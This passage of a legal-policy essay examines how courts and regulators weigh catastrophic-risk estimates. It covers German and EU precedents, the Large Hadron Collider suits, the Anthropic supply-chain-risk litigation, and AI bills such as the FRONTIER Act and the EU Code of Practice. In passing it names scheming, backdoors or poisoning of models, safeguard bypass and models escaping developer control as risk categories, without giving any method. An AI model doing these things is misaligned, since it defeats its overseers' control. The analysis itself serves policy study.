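### Residual risk in Germany, hypothetical risk in Europe

German judges approached the problem through their constitution, which obliges the state to protect life. In the 1970s a farmer challenged the licence for a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law authorising the licence. The court said that requiring lawmakers to exclude every danger with absolute certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any official approval of technology. Once officials have excluded harm as far as "practical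 reason" allows, citizens must accept what the judges called the residual risk.

The first step is demanding because the law required every precaution that was necessary according to the latest science, and officials had to refuse the licence if engineers could not yet build one of them. The same rule for AI would prevent a developer from arguing that a safeguard is unnecessary because nobody has invented it yet. The weakness is that the court in *Kalkar* did not specify how improbable a harm must be before practical reason rules it out, so a judge could accept both a 1 in 10,000 risk and a 1 in a billion risk. The reactor's owners finished building it in 1985 but abandoned it in 1991 without ever running it.

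The European Union's courts have focused more on how much evidence a ban needs than on which risks people must accept. In 1998 the Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth, because officials feared it would breed resistant bacteria that could spread to people. The Union's scientific committee thought the evidence did not justify a ban, and the drug's maker, Pfizer, sued.

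In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court held that officials may act before harm is proven, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. They must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and if they reject their advisers' conclusion, they must give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court found that the Council had met these requirements and upheld the ban.

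*Pfizer* gives an AI regulator a workable rule for disagreeing with a safety case or an outside evaluator. The regulator could reject METR's view that a model's risk is low, for example, but would have to engage with the evidence behind it. The rule suits dangers whose mechanism is known but whose size is not, such as attackers getting past safeguards. It is less useful for dangers such as scheming, where experts still dispute the mechanism.

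### The lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider

Courts have ruled at least twice on claims that an activity might destroy the Earth, both times without weighing the risk. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the United States from helping to start the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared that it would create a black hole or strange matter. The judge dismissed the case because the American contribution, about $531 million, was too small a share of the project for the National Environmental Policy Act to apply. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on different grounds, holding that a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner the right to sue.

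Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint the same year. The claimant wanted the German government to use its influence to stop the experiments. The judges answered that general distrust of physics was not enough, and that she had to explain how the experiments might cause the harm she alleged, even when that harm was the destruction of the planet. Requiring such an explanation is a sensible defence against claims that rest entirely on the size of the disaster.

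Eric Johnson, an American law professor, thought courts would eventually need a way to decide whether the collider was safe, instead of finding reasons to avoid the question. A judge can't check the physics, and almost everyone who can either works on the collider or hopes to use its results. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson proposed that judges examine the experts instead. They could ask whether the underlying theory is new or unsettled, whether the safety work shows signs of carelessness, whether the group tends to dismiss outsiders, and who would lose money or reputation if the collider were found unsafe.

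The collider's history shows why this might be useful. Physicists first believed that the machine could not make black holes. When new theories suggested that it could, they argued that the holes would evaporate at once. A later report added that even if they did not, dense stars had survived natural collisions of the same kind. Each later argument may be sound, but a judge who knew that the first had failed would have reason not to treat the next as infallible. This history is evidence of how likely an argument is to be flawed. Ord and colleagues needed that probability for their formula and had to take it from rough averages across science.

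A hostile lawyer could use the questions in Johnson's method against vaccines or bridges, because every technical field has experts with a stake in the outcome and theories that have been revised. The questions are safest when used to decide how far to trust an extremely low estimate, where a small chance of error makes a large difference. They should apply to both sides, since an expert who has warned of disaster from every new model since 2022 also has a reputation at stake.

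### Anthropic v. Department of War

In 2026, American courts reviewed an official finding that an AI company was a danger. The case showed how judges react when officials call an AI system risky but offer little support for the claim, though it did not concern a probability of catastrophe.

Anthropic's terms for military customers barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a "supply-chain risk" and told military contractors not to do business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two statutes, so Anthropic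 had to challenge it in two different courts.

Section 3252, the statute in the California case, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" them. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, dated the first working day after Hegseth's order. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, that the model might "drift" as the company added new data, and that a "black box" from a hostile company could contain hidden backdoors. He did not explain how Anthropic would do any of this or estimate how likely it was.

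Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new model before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

Judge Rita Lin had temporarily blocked the designation in March. At a July hearing, which Parloff (2026) reported live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, she asked the government's lawyer for "articulable facts" behind the fear of poisoning. He pointed to the refusal to allow all lawful uses, an Anthropic executive's question about Claude's role in a military operation, and the company's public airing of the dispute. He also argued that an AI model, unlike a rifle, can't be taken apart and checked.

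Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A judge may grant summary judgment, a final decision without a trial, when the important facts are not in dispute. She held that Section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms, and that even with "maximum deference" she could find no basis for suspecting sabotage.

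She also found the designation arbitrary under the *State Farm* tests because the reasons for it were implausible and contradicted the evidence. The law required the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure would work. The record contained only a bare statement that none would, even though the department could have stopped buying Claude. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the designation, he emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated fear was a pretext for punishing a critic.

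The most important point for AI safety is the government's concession that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. If opacity alone justified an order, an official could use the same memo against every frontier developer, and no developer could do anything to change the finding. As in the blue bus example, the order would rest on evidence about a class of models instead of evidence about the particular model.

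The ruling is a less certain guide to how a court would treat an official who acted honestly but in a hurry. Lin also held that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and its right to a hearing, and the evidence of retaliation affects the whole opinion. A regulator who wrote only a short memo but had a real test result and no motive to retaliate might do much better in court.

A court that finds an order badly reasoned can cancel it, or send it back for better reasons and leave it in force meanwhile. The government asked Lin for the second remedy. She refused because the errors were serious and the government had shown no harm from the five months in which her earlier order had blocked the designation. If a regulator had halted a model based on a flawed but plausible finding of mass danger, it would often be wiser to leave the order in force while the regulator reconsidered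 its reasons.

### The same facts in Washington

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, required Anthropic to file its other challenge directly in the D.C. Circuit. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This is the same kind of weighing as in Kaplan's formula, but without numbers.

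In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. On the majority's reading, the company's restrictions on Claude could themselves be the risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about deceptive and intentionally subversive acts, and pointed out that the majority's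 definition turned the company's restrictions from a risk into "a certainty".

Much of the disagreement between the two courts was therefore about what the government had to prove. If the risk is secret sabotage, officials need some reason to expect it, and Lin found none. But the contract is enough to prove the risk if it means that a supplier will limit what its product does. An AI statute that defines "risk" loosely could likewise let a finding stand on very little evidence, and after *Loper Bright* nobody can be sure what the word means until judges have decided.

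The judges also gave different weight to the model's opacity. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Lin gave opacity little weight because it was true of every developer's models. The D.C. Circuit also said that it owed the department more deference on national security. A civilian regulator might not receive the same deference, though one concerned about AI-enabled biological weapons would ask for it.

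Both rulings have critics. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That concern is reasonable, but it is a better reason to buy from another supplier than to make a finding of sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the Washington majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had explained what threats it had in mind.

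Neither court had to assess a number, because the department never said how likely sabotage was or how many people it might harm. The rulings therefore do not settle how judges would treat a regulator who relied on the 1 in 50 estimate and disclosed every input. *Benzene* and *New York v. NRC* are better guides to that question.

The litigation continues. The government appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit in April (Anthropic, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost there, and they had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that they would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

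## What AI laws and bills require officials and courts to find

None of the main AI safety laws or bills sets a probability at which a model becomes too dangerous. Legislators have set numerical thresholds for the size of a catastrophe, usually more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and for the computing power used to train a model. For the probability, they use words such as "material", "imminent" and "acceptable". An official presented with the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 and the opposing expert's estimate of 1 in 50 must therefore decide both which to believe and how much risk the law allows.

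### The key words in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the most detailed of the American bills, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to harm of that size in a single incident. The model must have given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

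"Foreseeable" excludes little, since a developer that has written down a probability has plainly foreseen the danger. The word "material" is much more important, but the bill doesn't define it. Judges might borrow from securities law, where companies must disclose material facts. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A judge who followed *Basic* could call even a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death material. Another judge might look to what society tolerates from other industries, such as the British limit of 1 in 5,000 for an accident that kills 50 people, and decide that the same chance is not material.

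If a probability of 1 in 10,000 is material, the developer's own safety case is enough to prove a material risk, and it no longer matters which expert is right. The developer is then penalised for reporting its estimate candidly. Congress could remove this penalty by stating what probability counts as material.

Emergency orders require an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because "present" describes the risk, a model now on the market poses a present risk even if any catastrophe is years away. This is broader than the ordinary use of "imminent" for a disaster that is about to happen. The Supreme Court read a hazardous waste law similarly in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), holding that the threat must exist now, although its effects may come later.

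A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" redundant, because every deployed model with a catastrophic risk would qualify. The bill also requires outside reviewers to report whether a newly found problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk, which implies that some catastrophic risks are not imminent. The regulator has the better argument because courts usually follow a statute's own definitions, but the question is close and a judge could rule for either side.

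The bill's third test is whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is close to the cost comparison in Kaplan's formula. If the $10 million in the running example is the whole benefit of a year's deployment, the model passes under the developer's estimate, which gives an expected loss of $1 million, but fails under the expert's, which gives $200 million.

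The test makes the benefits as important as the risk. A developer that forecast $300 million in benefits would pass even on the expert's estimate, and the bill does not specify whether the developer's own profits count. The test also does not require cheap precautions once the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would remove 90% of the risk the expert estimated, saving an expected $180 million. The British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable would require the safeguard, but the FRONTIER Act's definition would not, because the $300 million in benefits already exceeds the $200 million in expected harm.

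The bill directs outside reviewers to apply this test and the developer to respond to their recommendations, but no provision directly forbids releasing a model that fails. The Commerce Department could write regulations that require corrective action in some circumstances. Otherwise, the main way to stop the model is an emergency order, and the bill does not mention benefits in its provisions on such orders.

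### From a preliminary determination to a court ruling

The Secretary of Commerce could begin with a provisional order, which would require only a "preliminary determination" that the risk is imminent. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The order could stop short of a complete halt by restricting only particular users or uses, or by applying only while a certain safeguard was missing.

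The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The restriction would end when the provisional order lapsed unless the Secretary had issued a final order by then. A final order would require a written finding that states its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary had published methods for judging such risks, the finding would also have to include a technical assessment that applies them. This gives a Secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish methods, so a better bill would require publication.

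At the hearing the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase either, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending a company suspected of misconduct, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. In 1972 the D.C. Circuit compared it to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. On that reading, a hearing officer who thought the expert's estimate of 1 in 50 only 30% likely to be right could still uphold the order if the expert's inputs held up under questioning. The burden of proof would then protect the developer much less than it appears to.

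The developer would argue that evidence is adequate only if it makes the Secretary's case more likely than not, the usual standard in formal agency hearings. At 30% credence, the choice between these readings would probably decide the case. The Secretary might avoid the problem by arguing that the averaged risk of 6 in 1,000 is itself material, but the bill does not specify whether adjudicators should average the estimates or choose between them.

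At the hearing, the developer can see everything the Secretary relied on, which is more than the disability claimant got in *Biestek*. But the Secretary or someone the Secretary appoints runs the hearing, so the official who issued the order also decides whether the evidence for it was good enough.

No court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington could then set aside the final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. A lawsuit would not automatically suspend the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate violations could lead to up to ten years in prison.

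Supporters of this design can argue that a dangerous model could be misused before a trial takes place. On the expert's figure, the risk over the 45 days of a provisional order is about 1 in 400, which gives an expected loss of about $25 million. A mistaken halt of the same length would lose a little over $1 million. If the expert might well be right, it makes sense to order the halt before the trial. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's Republican sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, says it would also give developers "clear rules of the road", but the bill's undefined words make that doubtful.

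The main danger is that a Secretary with a grudge could abuse this power by shutting a product down for six weeks on little evidence. A rival could take the product's customers before any judge reviewed that evidence. Anthropic's treatment in 2026 shows that this worry is not just theoretical. In addition to the military designation, the Commerce Department used export controls against the company's models, and Just Security found it unclear why officials had singled them out.

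The bill makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason, such as loyalty, procurement or foreign access, could argue that this clause did not apply, as the Department of War might have done when it called Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The bill would also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the Secretary could not use an emergency order against those models, however strong the evidence of risk.

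### Licensing the outside reviewers

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization". These reviewers would see unredacted records and report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If they decided that a model fell short in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

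A reviewer would need a federal licence, and would have to show that its methods were adequate and that it was independent of the AI industry. The government would have to revoke the licence if that independence was compromised, if the reviewer's methods became obsolete, or if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, the reviewer would keep its licence if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This rule gives a reviewer a strong reason not to accept a figure of 1 in 10,000 without checking it carefully.

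The bill leaves the details of independence to regulations, which will be hard to write. A strict rule might exclude METR because its staff have social ties to AI companies, while a lax one would permit firms that get most of their income from a single developer. Whatever the rule, the developer would still choose its reviewer and pay for the work.

Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue the reviewer. The bill gives the reviewer immunity unless it committed "willful misconduct" that caused death or serious physical injury, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of this term from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. Under that law, a claimant must show that the defendant meant to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification and disregarded an obvious and very great risk. A reviewer that accepted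 the 1 in 10,000 estimate out of laziness, without checking its inputs, would keep its immunity.

The best argument for this immunity is that no small firm could insure itself against a $10 billion catastrophe, so without protection there might be no reviewers to hire. But ordinary carelessness is the most likely reason a bad estimate would get through, and under the immunity only the threat of losing a licence would discourage it. Making reviewers liable for carelessness up to a fixed cap would keep them insurable and give them a stronger reason to be careful.

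### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the usual thresholds. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The list omits chemical attacks, which the FRONTIER Act covers. If half of the expert's 1 in 50 came from chemical poisonings, only the remaining 1 in 100 would count toward blocking the model.

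The most important difference is that, under the draft, the Commerce Department could not issue an order itself and would have to persuade a federal judge. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. Normally the official decides and the judge only checks the official's reasons. Under the draft, a judge with no technical staff would have to choose between the estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50.

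The judge would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft has no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. A sensible judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since the order is meant to prevent it, but a developer's lawyer would use the omission.

Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that developers could pay evaluators so long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, predicted in Hashim's article that evaluators would compete to offer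 "the least bothersome audits available". The payment rule would not prevent this, because a developer could hire a different evaluator next time.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and compared the proposal to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He accepted that the bar must not be "so high that the power never gets used", and said the thresholds for harm came from California law.

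The comparison with workplace safety partly undermines the draft. Mowshowitz replies that labour officials who find an imminent danger can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. The order lasts up to five days and lets officials halt the activity before the case is argued. Mowshowitz also thinks that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information inside the company, which would make it hard to build a detailed case quickly.

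Judicial control is still useful. Judge Lin's ruling on the Anthropic designation shows that a court can expose a finding with no evidence behind it, and under the FRONTIER Act no court could do so for the first several weeks. Combining the two designs might be best. The Secretary could order an immediate halt that lapsed after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it, and the judge could ask whether the risk estimate had checkable support instead of choosing the better expert. The draft's main protection against abuse would then cause little delay.

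Both bills would override state laws on the same subjects, but Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin thinks this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. But the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates its own development. Anthropic later said it would revise the wording on state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

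### Other federal proposals

One bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down models. A security agency is more likely to rely on classified intelligence that the developer cannot check, and judges may defer to it more, as the D.C. Circuit did to the Department of War. An agency that can use secret evidence should at least have to show it to a judge in private.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar anyone from deploying one of the most advanced AI models without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A court could easily decide whether a developer had taken part, and would not need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to do so. The government would also get its own test results instead of relying on the developer's. But the bill as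 introduced does not require a model to do well in the tests. It leaves how much risk to accept to later legislation, for which the department would propose a plan.

Congress has passed none of these. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a House committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of 17 September, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic has only circulated its proposal as a draft.

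### California and New York

Much of this vocabulary comes from California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as the FRONTIER Act, including "foreseeable and material", but doesn't empower anyone to halt a model for being too dangerous. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk, though the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

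A court applying SB 53 would mostly have to decide whether the developer kept its promises and told the truth. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, said it formalized practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. Broken promises and false statements are much easier to prove than the risk itself. If the developer in the running example published a risk estimate of 1 in 10,000 while its own staff put the risk at 1 in 500, internal emails could establish the violation even if nobody knew which figure was right.

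The disadvantage is that a company chooses the promises it must keep. If its framework forbids release above a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, a court can compare that limit with the company's own assessment, but a violation is very hard to prove when the framework promises only that risks will be "acceptable". The law thus gives developers a reason to avoid numbers beyond their fear of juries.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A court would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable. Before signing the bill in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators to remove the ban on release and replace much of the bill with rules modelled on California's. The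 amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals won little support, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The modest laws were easier to pass partly because they did not require anyone to decide how much risk is too much. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules of this kind, including, according to Rep. Trahan's office, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure.

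### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the systemic risks, but the Act does not specify how low the risks must be.

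The Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. A company that signs it must decide in advance how it will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For the main dangers, which include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the company must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The company may add probability estimates but does not have to. It must explain why staying within its tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

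The company must also leave a safety margin for things that could make its assessment too optimistic, such as tests that fail to bring out the model's full abilities, later improvements to the model, and attackers who bypass the safeguards. If the risk is still acceptable, the company may go ahead. If not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, or reduce the risk and assess it again.

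Suppose the developer in the running example sets its limit at a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and requires every estimate to be ten times lower than that to allow for error. Its headline figure of 1 in 10,000 just passes. The figure of 6 in 10,000, which allows for the chance that the argument is flawed, is below the limit but not ten times below it, so it fails. The official reviewing the justification should therefore ask which figure the company compared with its limit. A company could also pass by choosing a higher limit, and the Code contains no number the official could use to check that choice.

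Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If its tests raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict or recall a model where that is "necessary and appropriate", a phrase that doesn't specify how probable the harm must be or how strong the proof. A developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which would probably ask for the scientific support that *Pfizer* required.

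Critics can fairly object that the developer both writes the criteria and decides whether it has met them. Supporters can answer that nobody knows enough to set one limit for every model, and that a public official would struggle to justify a number that experts cannot agree on. That is a good reason for flexibility in the first years, but it becomes weaker as the AI Office reads and compares more justifications. The Office could then publish the lowest standard it will accept. Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still comply with the Act by other means, which includes justifying a release.

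### The running example under three sets of rules

Suppose the adjudicator still gives 70% credence to the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 and 30% to the expert's estimate of 1 in 50. The table shows the most likely results, assuming the judge under Anthropic's draft applies the ordinary civil standard.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge | Developer |
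| Who must justify their position | The Secretary, with "adequate evidence" | The Commerce Department | The developer, to the AI Office |
| Likely result | Halt upheld | No halt | Release, unless the AI Office objects to the justification |
| What decides it | The meaning of "adequate evidence" | The burden of proof, and "imminent" | The developer's criteria and safety margin |

Under the FRONTIER Act, lowering the expert's estimate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 would probably not change the outcome, because both figures are far above any risk a court would dismiss as immaterial. The estimate would matter if it were 1 in 5,000, because a judge could reasonably disagree with the Secretary about whether a risk that small is material.

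Under Anthropic's draft, the department loses if the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the expert is right, because it has not shown that the expert is probably right. If the judge's credence rose to 60%, the outcome would depend on the meaning of "imminent". The expert's estimate of 1 in 50 amounts to about 1 in 600 for the next month. A judge who takes "imminent" to mean that the catastrophe is about to happen would refuse the order even if everyone agreed on the estimate. A judge who takes it to mean that the danger already exists would grant the order, unless the harm to users seemed greater.

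Under the EU Code, the developer can release the model without first refuting the expert, but it must explain why its estimate is sound. The AI Office can reject an explanation that ignores the expert's evidence about shared weaknesses in the safeguards. If the Office is short of staff or slow to read the file, the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 will stand by default.
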